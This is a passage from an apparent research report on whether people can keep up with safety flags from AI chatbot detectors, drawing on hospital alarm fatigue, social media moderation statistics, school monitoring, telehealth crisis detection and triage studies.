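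Clinicians accepted 10 percent fewer reminders for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that were repeats for the same patient. This fits both explanations, because a repeat takes time to dismiss and also leads the clinician to expect nothing new from the system.

People might also just get used to an alert, however useful it is. Ancker and colleagues tested this with six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance clearly fell over time for only one, about flu shots, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to settle the question. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

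Learned distrust seems to explain most of the differences between kinds of alert, and overload seems to make things worse when several alerts arrive together. Learned distrust also fits the conflicting results from Philadelphia, because an experienced nurse would learn very little from two more hours of false alarms.

### What reduced the alarms

Hospitals can set monitors to wait before sounding an alarm. In the cardiac unit that Drew and colleagues studied, monitors gave 6,196 alarms in a month for a change in the heart signal that can mean poor blood supply. The change counts as a sign of poor blood supply only if it lasts at least a minute, and 91 percent of the alarms ended sooner. A one-minute delay would have prevented those alarms without losing any that met the criterion, though the same delay would be dangerous for alarms that signal a stopped heart.

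Staff can also set alarm limits for each patient. One patient in San Francisco with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off 211 alarms an hour for six days because the patient's heart rate hovered around the default limit of 130 and nobody had raised the limit. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) describes a project in which adjusting limits by around 15 percent cut alarms that required no action by up to 43 percent. The paper also reviews a study in which alarms increased after staff adjusted limits, and cites a meta-analysis that found attempts to reduce alarms had only a small effect.

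Combining methods has sometimes worked better. Philips (2026) summarizes a project by Pater and colleagues that combined several changes at a children's hospital over a long period. Alarm notifications fell by more than two-thirds, from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day, with no change in emergency team calls or transfers to intensive care. Philips makes patient monitors, so it has an interest in such results, and emergencies are rare enough that a small increase could go unnoticed.

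New settings do not always help staff, though. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports a small pilot in which new defaults and ordinary training did not reduce alarm fatigue. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 39 percent of alarms before the hospital introduced a manual and 47 percent afterward. The share of false alarms fell over the same period, but the nurses also received training, so it isn't clear which change helped.

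Another approach is to make alarms easier to check. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, nurses with a smartwatch that helped them check alarms responded to actionable ones in a median of 3.3 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes without it. They also responded faster to alarms that needed no action.

For prescribing alerts, the obvious remedy is to remove the useless ones. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52 to 70 percent of its allergy alerts, because those patients had apparently tolerated the drug before. But the override rate can be a misleading measure of success. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after the hospital dropped irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital deletes 500 that they always override, the override rate falls by the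 same amount, even though pharmacists respond to the remaining alerts as they did before.

Little is known about whether any of this makes patients healthier. Ferreira and colleagues found that studies rarely measured patient outcomes and mainly looked at the number of alarms and nurses' fatigue and knowledge.

### AI as a filter and as a source of alerts

Newer systems use AI to decide which alarms people should see, but the evidence so far is thin. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a review from October 2026, concludes that AI may get better at recognizing false alarms, but that little evidence from real use shows it reduces illness or deaths. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, from July 2026, reports that software that learns from each prescriber's responses has proved feasible in hospitals, but only at single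 sites.

Software that learns from prescribers' responses could learn to hide important warnings. At the Alabama hospital, prescribers overrode 98.5 percent of the warnings about life-threatening reactions. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it trained its detector on its reviewers' dismissals, because the detector would learn to ignore what tired reviewers overlook as well as what is harmless.

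AI and new sensors can also add to the number of alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and in 30 of them the effects were mainly negative. Some hospitals turned the alarms off. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, all 14 staff interviewed at a heart surgery unit raised alarm fatigue when asked about bringing in AI. One estimated that about 85 percent of alarms were false but felt ethically obliged to check every alarm.

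Sometimes the fault is a simple design error that better-rested nurses could not fix. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to help nurses arrange suicide assessments. It went off because of diagnoses such as depression on a patient's general problem list, instead of the reason for the current admission.

### Where chat review differs

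Nurses can check a doubtful alarm by looking at the child, whereas reviewers who doubt a flag can only read more. Alarms are also quick to check. In one study, about three-quarters of infusion pump alarms took a minute or less to resolve and 8 percent took more than four minutes, according to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*. If each of the 187 daily alarms at a San Francisco bed took ten minutes, the time assumed earlier for a flag, every bed would need 31 hours of attention a day. Nurses cope with that volume by ignoring most alarms or dismissing them at a glance, but reviewers who did the same would be deciding without having read the conversation.

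Waiting is also riskier in chat review than in a hospital. When a monitor's alarm stops, the patient's oxygen has usually recovered or the sensor has started working again. A user who describes a plan to cause harm and then stops writing may have gone to bed or may be carrying it out. A delay that filters out brief alarms in a hospital could therefore filter out some of the most urgent conversations.

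Nurses also usually find out what happened to the patient, so they can learn which alarms to distrust. Reviewers seldom get that feedback, so they might come to distrust every flag. That would be more like the Alabama prescribers' response to allergy alerts than the Philadelphia nurses' response to heart alarms.

Fatigue caused by interruptions should be less of a problem for reviewers than for hospital staff. Alarms and reminders interrupt staff who are busy with something else, while reading flags is a reviewer's main job. Reviewers also can't finish a shift without at least opening the cases.

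### Why extra flags can cost true cases

Despite these differences, precision probably affects how reviewers respond. People gave more attention to alerts that had proved useful, both at the bedside and when prescribing. The laboratory finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare also supports this expectation. None of the hospital studies changed precision alone, so they don't show how large the effect would be in chat review.

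Even a modest effect could cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive detector. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, doubling the flags to 100 added one true case to the original eight. If reviewers recognized seven of the eight, they must now recognize at least seven of the nine, or 78 percent, for the company to help as many people as before. If the extra false flags make reviewers so careless that they recognize only six, the company helps fewer people with the more sensitive detector.

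Ancker and colleagues suggest showing clinicians fewer repeated reminders for the same patient. In chat, however, repetition may be the warning sign, as with the man who wrote about his former colleague over several evenings. A company could instead combine a user's flags into one case, so that the reviewer opens it once and sees how the messages developed.

Companies could also study alert fatigue with far less work than hospitals can. The larger Philadelphia study took its three main staff about 3,400 hours, much of it spent setting up cameras and watching video. A chat company can log when each flag appears, when someone opens it and what they decide. Before adding a new category of flags for everyone, it could send the new flags to half of its reviewers and insert the same known dangerous conversations into both groups' queues. It could then compare how many of those conversations each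 group missed to see whether the extra flags made reviewers miss more.

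## Speed, error and strain in content moderation

Social media companies employ thousands of *content moderators*, who decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules. Like the people who check flagged chatbot conversations, they mostly look at material that software or other users have flagged. Outsiders know much more about moderators' speed and mistakes than about those of chatbot reviewers, partly because the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish figures twice a year.

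### Fewer moderators, more software

The best-known figures come from a 2020 report by Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern School of Business. About 15,000 people then reviewed three million Facebook items a day and got roughly 10 percent, or 300,000, wrong.

Platforms have since handed much of this work to software. Hutchinson reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) that Meta was using AI for half of its content review by June 2026 and planned to replace 90 percent of its review staff. The number of moderators Meta reports for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to 5,900 in August, according to Social Media Today. TikTok's EU team, already 41 percent smaller than in 2024, grew by 64 people in the latest half-year. But Social Media Today noted that software removed 94.1 percent of the roughly 104 million uploads TikTok took down in the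 first half of 2026 without human review.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that in its latest tests, AI made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. If people still got 10 percent of decisions wrong, the AI would get 8.7 percent wrong. Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the AI handles nuance badly, particularly outside English. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams" that had lost up to two-thirds of their staff. Meta's account of the AI and its employees' account could both be true, since an average over many simple posts can hide failures on the few that need interpretation, and intimate conversations are more like those few.

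Small languages had few reviewers even before the latest cuts. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists about 7,900 reviewers for the EU's official languages, two-thirds of them for Spanish or Portuguese. Estonian and Latvian had three each, Maltese had one and Irish had none. Three people each working forty hours a week can cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours.

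### Seconds per decision

Moderators in India assess about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That leaves 19 seconds per item if they take no breaks. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites a slower rate of 600 to 800 items a day from Barrett's report, and assumes 100 tweets an hour in its own calculations. In an experiment with shopping videos, *VideoModerator* (2021) found that AI hints made people faster and more accurate.

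| Task | Seconds per item | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed posts, India | 19 | 1,500 per shift |
| Mixed posts, 2020 report | 36 to 48 | 600 to 800 per day |
| Tweets | 36 | Assumed |
| Shopping videos, ordinary tool | 39.6 | Measured; 62% correct |
| Shopping videos, AI hints | 32.5 | Measured; 72% correct |

Individual cases vary far more than these averages. A Facebook reviewer may need anything from a few seconds to many minutes for one case, according to *QUEST* (2021), a paper on simulating the company's review queues. Dividing three million daily items by 15,000 staff would also understate reviewers' speed, giving only 200 items each per day instead of 600 to 800. Days off explain part of the gap, and reviewers also spend time labeling examples to train software.

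The estimates for chatbots assumed ten minutes per flag. At the Indian pace of 19 seconds, reviewing the flags for suicidal planning would take about 2,400 people instead of 75,600. But a person reading 250 words a minute gets through only about 80 words in 19 seconds, roughly a quarter of one message and its reply. A company could truthfully say that people had reviewed every flag, even though nobody had read much of any conversation.

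Targets also influence which cases moderators choose. The University of Queensland's research found that the Indian moderators often took the items quickest to assess, which could leave harmful posts online and lead to the removal of harmless ones. Chat reviewers under similar targets would have reason to avoid long conversations.

### Which post comes next

Platforms use *priority queues*, in which the most important case goes first regardless of when it arrived. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes Meta's system. Each post joins a queue for its type, where software ranks posts by their predicted views, how severe the violation looks and how long a review will take. When a reviewer becomes free, the system gives them the top case from a queue that suits their language and other skills. Posts about suicide and terrorism get high priority, as do posts that are spreading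 fast.

Most of this ranking does not apply to private chats, which have no audience. A company would instead have to rank them mainly by severity and urgency, which are harder to predict than views.

Software that can't reliably identify hateful posts can still be useful for sorting them. Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 public tweets from one day in September 2022 and found that 0.29 percent were hateful. No detector they tried could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent that the software scored highest. Roughly one tweet in 22 in that group would be hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. The other half would be among the remaining tweets, where about one in 670 would be hateful.

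They then simulated moderators working down a list of tweets ranked by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the staff Twitter had reported, moderators would have prevented only 24.5 percent of exposure to hate on average across six languages. Preventing 80 percent of it in English would have cost about 1.3 percent of Twitter's yearly revenue. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that money limits moderation more than technology does. That conclusion applies less well to AI chats, because moderators can prevent a lot of exposure by removing a few popular tweets, but they have to handle each chat user in danger separately.

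Even with priority queues, moderation often takes hours. In the first half of 2025, Facebook's median time to act on a user's notice of illegal content was 9.2 hours. TikTok reviewed 88.7 percent of user-flagged content within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today. OpenAI's one-hour target for trusted contacts is much stricter. Facebook and Instagram decided appeals in a median of 0.9 hours, so quick decisions are possible at scale, although software may have made some of them.

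### What platforms report about their mistakes

Since the second half of 2025, the DSA's reporting rules have required platforms to report the accuracy, precision and sensitivity of their automated moderation in a standard format. Accuracy is the share of all items that the software judged correctly. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first results in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

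| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Almost everything on Facebook is harmless, so its software can be almost 100 percent accurate and still miss nearly half of all violations. A chatbot company could report similar accuracy for a detector that missed half the people in danger.

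TikTok seems to catch far more than Facebook, but the two probably tested their software on very different material. If a platform calculates all three figures from one set of items, they reveal how common violations were in that set:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × sensitivity + sensitivity ÷ precision)

The formula gives less than 1 percent for Facebook but 96 percent for TikTok, so almost everything in TikTok's test would have broken the rules. TikTok's 93.8 percent may therefore be a poor guide to what its software misses among ordinary uploads. For Snapchat the formula gives an impossible 145 percent, so its three figures can't all describe the same set.

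Definitions also change. TikTok (2025) announced 99.2 percent accuracy for the first half of 2025 but later reported 91.8 percent for the second half. Trujillo and colleagues also found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in one EU data source but no fully automated decisions in another.

Errors can look tiny when they are measured against all content posted instead of all content removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of all content posted on Facebook and Instagram. But Meta removed less than 1 percent of content in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). If both figures were just under these limits, about one removal in ten would have been wrong, similar to the error rate in 2020.

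Meta also has reviewers label samples to estimate how much harmful content people see. Late in 2025, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training and new procedures for reviewers. This shows that labeling errors can outweigh sampling error. Meta is now starting to use AI for these measurements.

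### What appeals reveal

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). The 30 percent is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think a decision was wrong.

Facebook reported that in the first half of 2025 it removed 23.8 million posts in the EU, received 2.25 million appeals and restored 786,000 posts. The restored posts equal 35 percent of the appeals but only 3 percent of the removals. The true share of wrongful removals could lie anywhere between those two figures, depending on how many people with a good case never appealed.

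The results also vary by topic. The table shows how much Facebook relied on software alone for each kind of removal and how often users won their appeals.

| Reason for removal | Removed by software alone | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 68% | 27% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
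| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |

Facebook still used people for about nine in ten removals for violence and incitement, the category closest to a chatbot user's violent plans. This suggests software had trouble telling real threats from jokes and quotations. Appeals over these removals succeeded less often than appeals over nudity removals, but that doesn't prove people judge better than software, because people and software handled different kinds of posts.

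Appeals can also reveal misses. When Facebook leaves a reported post up, the person who reported it can appeal. Users did this 1.94 million times in those six months, and Facebook then removed about 10 percent of the posts. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body, disagreed with platforms far more often, overturning 70 percent of the refusals to remove hate speech that it examined, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. Only the most persistent users take a dispute that far. Some of the centre's rulings went against platforms simply because they hadn't sent it the content, as TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains.

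Tonneau and colleagues avoided this selection by sampling tweets themselves. Five months after posting, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online, and violent ones were no more likely to be gone than the rest. Some disagreement about what is hateful is unavoidable, and the people labeling the tweets had a *kappa* of 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. But Twitter removed scams and adult content far more often than hate, so ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain why so much hate stayed up.

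Outsiders could carry out that audit because tweets are public, but only the company can sample private chats. Appeals reveal little about the cases that reviewers miss, because nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag about, for example, a man planning an attack.

### Suicide warnings on Facebook

Facebook has used software since 2017 to look for posts and live videos in which someone may be about to attempt suicide. Trained reviewers then decide whether to offer help or alert emergency services. In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the previous year, or roughly ten a day.

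This is probably the closest precedent among social networks for what OpenAI does, but like OpenAI's count of police referrals, the figure leaves out false alarms and people who were missed. Meta's newer EU figures don't supply those counts either. Facebook removed about 147,000 posts about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders in the first half of 2025 for breaking its rules, but the people who wrote them weren't necessarily in danger, and a farewell to friends may not break any rule.

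### Alerts about schoolchildren

School monitoring is a closer parallel because it covers private writing. Gaggle, an American company, scans what students write and upload on their school accounts. Its software flags signs of problems such as self-harm or violence, people screen the flags, and school officials receive the alerts that remain. About 1,500 school districts use it, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

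Companies that sell such software rarely reveal how often it is wrong, which makes it hard to compare Gaggle with GoGuardian, a competing service. But records that the Associated Press obtained through a public records request show that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 set off by homework, Fortune (2025) reported. So Gaggle's precision was a little over a third, about three times that of the example detector for suicidal planning. Some of the remaining alerts may still have been minor.

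Lawrence's earlier software, which searched for keywords, was far worse. It produced 546,572 detections in the period after Gaggle's launch, according to the Lawrence Journal-World, and a school official said most were false because the software could not account for context. Gaggle's alerts also overwhelmed the staff at first, and some of the less urgent ones came from college application essays about hardship.

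Administrators called in photography students because Gaggle had falsely flagged nudity in their work. One student later worked out that her flagged picture was a portrait of two girls in tank tops, according to the AI Incident Database. Current and former students sued the district, which has since replaced Gaggle with a similar service, as Smith reported in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*.

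*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that nearly 2,200 students in a Washington State district, about 10 percent of enrollment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert within a year. If the same share of ChatGPT's users set off an alert each year, that would be 120 million people, or 2.3 million a week, close to the 2.8 million weekly flags estimated for a detector with 99.9 percent specificity. The match may be partly coincidence, since Gaggle looks for more kinds of trouble and people have already screened its alerts.

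A counselor in the same district valued even mistaken alerts because they gave her a reason to meet students she didn't know. A chatbot company can't hold that kind of meeting, so a false alarm helps its users less.

It is unclear whether monitoring protects children. Gaggle says it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF points out that the company designed the measure itself. According to *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, reporters found no independent study showing that such surveillance makes students safer. They also found that anyone with a link could open screenshots of students' writing, some of it about suicide attempts. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but leaves the links open until then so that school staff can respond quickly to late-night alerts on their phones. Faster review at a chat company could likewise weaken the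 protection of what users confide.

### What the work does to reviewers

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 166 moderators in countries such as India and the Philippines, and 19 in the United States. It compared the American moderators with 26 people who labeled data or provided technical support.

| Measure | International moderators | US moderators | US comparison group |
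|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD (questionnaire) | 26% | 26% | 15% |
| Probable depression (questionnaire) | 48% | 42% | 31% |
| Current PTSD (clinical interview) | – | 1 of 19 | 0 of 26 |
| Current mood disorder (clinical interview) | – | 3 of 19 | 0 of 26 |

The interviews found far fewer disorders than the questionnaires, so the rates of 26 and 48 percent probably overstate how many moderators would receive a diagnosis. The difference between the two American groups on the questionnaires could be due to chance. But interviewers, using more careful methods, rated the moderators' symptoms as clearly worse on average. The study can't show that the job caused this, because nobody assessed the moderators before they started.

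Two earlier surveys by the psychologist Spence and colleagues, of 167 and 160 moderators, found more distress among those who saw more disturbing material. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and daily hours of exposure. They suspect that employers' limits on exposure left too little variation in hours to detect one. The international moderators averaged three hours of distressing content a day and the American ones under five. Stress and negative thoughts predicted symptoms better than hours of exposure did, as did a poor workplace culture in the case of depression.

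Exposure limits reduce throughput, but how much depends on what counts as exposure. Suppose a company allows three hours of distressing material in a six-hour reading day. If every flag counts, it needs twice as many reviewers. If only true cases count, the limit hardly matters at 12 percent precision, because reviewers spend about 43 minutes a day on them. A more precise detector saves reading time but makes each hour harder to bear, because more of the flags are true cases. At 57 percent precision, reviewers would spend almost three and a half hours a day on true cases, so the company would need about 18,000 people instead of 15,700 to stay within the limit.

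Breaks and counseling also take time, and some employers resist them. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* reports that some supervisors threatened workers who took more than an hour and a half of well-being breaks a week, less than 4 percent of a forty-hour week. A union alliance wants companies to abolish quotas for the most disturbing content, according to UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain*. But neglecting reviewers can be expensive. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay American moderators $52 million over harm to their mental health, according to Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'*.

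In earlier experiments reviewed in *HateBuffer* (2025), blurring images or turning them gray reduced moderators' distress without reducing their accuracy. The paper tries something similar for hateful text by softening its wording. That would be risky for chats, because reviewers may need the exact words to tell despair from a plan to act on it.

The moderators in Gauthier's study mostly saw sexual, terrorist or child abuse material, so their rates of illness may not apply to people who review AI conversations. These reviewers would see fewer gruesome images, but might spend much longer with one person's despair and never learn whether that person survived.

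### Why a conversation takes longer to judge

A moderator can usually see the whole post and check it against a written rule. A chat reviewer may need half an hour to read one week of an average user's messages, and then has to judge what that user is likely to do.

The danger may also build up slowly across messages, as with the man who asked when the office car park empties. A reviewer with 19 seconds for each of his messages would probably approve any one of them.

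Role play also makes messages harder to judge. Gaggle's alerts about homework show how easily fiction can be flagged as a confession, but school officials could at least check the assignment. A chatbot user may play a character for weeks, with the chatbot playing along. If the character says he will kill someone tonight, the reviewer has to find where the story began and check whether the user has since started talking about a real person.

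Other people also see posts. Friends may know that the author is joking, or they may report the post or phone the author. In a private chat, the only other participant is the chatbot. The reviewer can't ask anyone who knows the user, and contacting a parent or the police to find out more means acting on the suspicion.

Facebook's 10 percent error rate is therefore a poor guide to chat review. Ten minutes per case should allow better decisions than forty seconds, but chat decisions are harder, and nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

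## Triage in telehealth and on crisis lines

Staff at telehealth companies and crisis lines also assess distressed people they cannot see. Many of these services use *triage*, sorting cases by urgency so the most urgent come first. The main danger is *under-triage*, giving an urgent case too low a priority. Unlike chat reviewers, these staff can write back to the person or keep them on the phone.

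### Crisis messages at a telehealth company

Patients of Cerebral, an American online mental health company, can message their care team. Most messages concern things like appointments or medication, but some patients write during a crisis. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes software that searches messages for signs of suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury or domestic violence, and sends the ones it flags to a team of crisis specialists.

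A filter first discards every message that contains none of 275 words and phrases, such as "feel terrible". A statistical model then estimates the probability p that a remaining message is a crisis. To decide how cautious the model should be, Cerebral asked clinicians, managers and data scientists how many harmless messages they would read to avoid missing one crisis, and settled on twenty. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, a message is worth flagging when

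20 × p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. That holds only if the model's probabilities are accurate. In practice, Cerebral used a cutoff of 1 percent.

In October 2022 patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about 560 were crises.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 97.0% |
| Precision | 66% |
| Median time from message to specialist's decision, by day | 8 to 13 minutes |

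The 97.0 percent figure seems to cover only the messages that passed the filter. At 66 percent precision, the software raised about 280 false alarms among some 102,000 harmless messages, a specificity of 99.7 percent for all traffic.

Before Cerebral introduced the software, replies took more than nine hours on average. The improvement is probably large, but its exact size is unclear because the old figure is an average for chat messages in general and the new one is a median for flagged messages. A few very slow replies can raise an average a lot without changing the median. Most of the remaining delay came from the software, which ran only every ten minutes. Specialists typically marked a message within a minute of seeing it, but the measured time ended when they marked it, not when someone reached the patient.

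The reported sensitivity may be too high. Cerebral's staff read all messages regardless of the filter, but Swaminathan and colleagues counted a miss only if someone noticed the crisis and reported it to the specialists. They also give two different counts of the crisis messages that the filter discarded, 4 and 28. If 28 is correct, sensitivity was about 93 percent.

The same detector's precision would fall to about 15 percent on ChatGPT, where about 0.05 percent of messages show suicidal thoughts or intent, a tenth of the share that were crises at Cerebral. ChatGPT gets 2.5 billion messages a day, so its reviewers would receive eight million flags daily, while Cerebral's specialists received about 26.

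An earlier test suggests that the model was also poor at picking out the urgent message from someone who had been struggling all week, though it could tell a patient in trouble from one rescheduling an appointment. Many of the test's 481 messages came from the week before a patient's known crisis, and the model wrongly flagged 88 percent of the harmless ones.

### Who waits when software ranks the queue

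Crisis Text Line, an American charity, connects people who text it with volunteer counselors. When it started in 2013, counselors read all the waiting messages and chose whom to answer first, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*. The charity then tried moving texters up the queue if they used any of 50 words. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* explains that the list wrongly moved up people who wrote that they were not suicidal and missed someone walking toward a bridge. A statistical model trained on past conversations cut false alarms by 52 percent and the miss rate by 13 percent. Experience Magazine reported that "ibuprofen" and "bridge" were four times more likely than "suicide" to indicate high risk.

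Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a later version that identified 86 percent of people at severe, imminent risk. One evening in December 2017, when a viral Instagram post had brought in a record number of texters, this version moved someone who had overdosed to the top of the queue. A counselor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the person within an hour.

Swaminathan and colleagues report that machine ranking cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three. A quarter of them still waited at least 11 minutes, down from 35 minutes. The charity gives a more favorable account, saying it was "positioned" to serve 94 percent of high-risk texters in under five minutes. These figures can't describe the same people over the same period, so one may be a later result or use a narrower definition of high risk.

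Much less is known about texters whom the software ranks low. In an interview with the Mack Institute, the charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, compared the queue to an emergency room where a child with a sprained ankle might wait an hour. The Chronicle reported in 2016 that other texters' waits had also shortened, probably because counselors no longer spent time reading the whole queue. But Crisis Text Line's two accounts of its ranking give neither waiting times for this group nor the number who gave up.

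Queueing theory suggests that ranking people by urgency shortens the wait for some and lengthens it for others, but doesn't change the average wait if ranking saves no working time and urgent cases take as long as others. For example, if counselors are busy 95 percent of the time and people wait 20 minutes on average when served in order of arrival, the average would still be 20 minutes with ranking.

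| Share moved to the front | Their average wait | Everyone else's average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 1 minute | 22 minutes |
| 50% | 2 minutes | 38 minutes |

Ranking does little harm to the people it overlooks, as long as it moves few others ahead of them. If the software misses one in seven texters at severe risk, as Crisis Text Line's did, the missed texters wait 22 minutes instead of 20. But software that moves half the queue ahead nearly doubles their wait, and false alarms are the most likely reason for moving so many.

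The software also read only the opening messages, at least when Crisis Text Line wrote that account. A person who began with a complaint about work and mentioned the pills later would have waited with the low-risk group, though a counselor would eventually have heard about the pills. A chatbot user whom such software ranks low may never reach a person.

### How an average hides under-triage

Out-of-hours medical services have triaged patients by phone for decades. *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers et al., 2011) reviewed studies of how often phone triage was safe, meaning that staff did not underestimate the urgency of a case or fail to refer someone who needed care.

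| Callers | Studies | Safe triage |
|---|---|---|
| All real patients | 10 | 97% |
| Real patients with urgent problems | 5 | 89% |
| Simulated patients with urgent problems | 10 | 46% |

The average for all callers is high because most of them have nothing urgent, and nobody can under-triage a caller who can safely wait:

share of safe decisions = 1 − (share of callers who are urgent × share of urgent callers under-triaged)

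If 3 percent of callers need urgent care, a service that tells everyone to wait until morning will give safe advice to 97 percent of them while missing every urgent case. Facebook's near-perfect accuracy figure hid missed violations in the same way.

The gap between real and simulated patients is harder to explain. In most of these tests, callers described invented but dangerous symptoms. Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, had actors call 17 Dutch centers this way without revealing who they were. Staff underestimated the urgency in 41 percent of calls, according to the editorial *Telephone triage in out of hours call centres*, and family doctors did little better than less trained staff.

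Huibers and colleagues think that studies of real patients are more valid, because simulated callers present only a few, possibly complex, problems. But they note that researchers define the right answer for a simulated patient in advance, while experts who judge a real call afterward may already know that the patient recovered. The true figure for urgent callers could therefore be well below 89 percent but still above 46. Results from individual simulated-patient studies ranged from 9 to 100 percent, so the average is a poor guide to any particular service.

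*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 98,946 calls to NHS 111, England's urgent care line. An operator without medical training assessed each caller using software, and then a clinician, usually a nurse, called back. The researchers checked who went to hospital in the next 24 hours. Possible under-triage affected only 1.7 percent of all calls. But among patients whom emergency departments rated as very urgent or needing resuscitation, clinicians had told 16.4 percent that they could wait more than six hours. They had told 18.6 percent of patients admitted to a ward the same.

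Not all of these were mistakes. Some patients may have become worse after the call, and 63 percent of the possibly under-triaged patients who were admitted went home within a day. The clinicians were also much more precise than the operators. Of the callers whom clinicians rated as needing care within two hours, 46 percent went to an emergency department, compared with 21 percent of those the operators rated that way. But the clinicians caught fewer of the patients who would be admitted, rating 81.5 percent of them as needing care within six hours, compared with 94.1 percent for the operators.

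Under-triage of patients who were later admitted was more common between midnight and 6 a.m. and in calls of under five minutes, but which clinician took the call mattered far more. After adjustment for patients' age, symptoms and other factors, the odds of under-triage were about 16 times higher for clinicians near the top of the range than for those near the bottom. If chat reviewers differ anywhere near as much, an average error rate would be of very little use to a user in danger, because the outcome would depend on which reviewer opened the case.

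Patients can also correct mistakes in telephone triage. Huibers and colleagues point out that those who still feel unsafe often call again, usually before serious harm occurs. AI users can't correct a wrongly dismissed flag this way, because they don't know about it.

### If every case went to a crisis line

When a chat reviewer decides that someone is in danger, another person has to help. In the United States that might be a counselor at the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 centers that people can call, text or message online. The lifeline received about 7.4 million contacts in the year to September 2025, 23 percent more than the year before, according to *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit agency.

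| October 2024 to September 2025 | Calls | Texts | Online chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| Answer rate, by month | 89–90% | 95–99% | 77–95% |
| Average wait, by month | About 30 seconds | 1 to 9 minutes | 1 to 5 minutes |

With about five million calls, a national answer rate of 90 percent leaves half a million unanswered, although some of those callers changed their minds or lost the connection. Answer rates also vary by state. In-state counselors in Alabama answered 93 percent of calls in June 2026, after an average of 17 seconds, according to the Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026). But GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) found that one state answered only 57 percent of its calls in September 2025.

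Officials told GAO that a surge in texts and chats in June and July 2024 lengthened waits, and that answer rates fell in summer 2025 partly because conversations had become longer.

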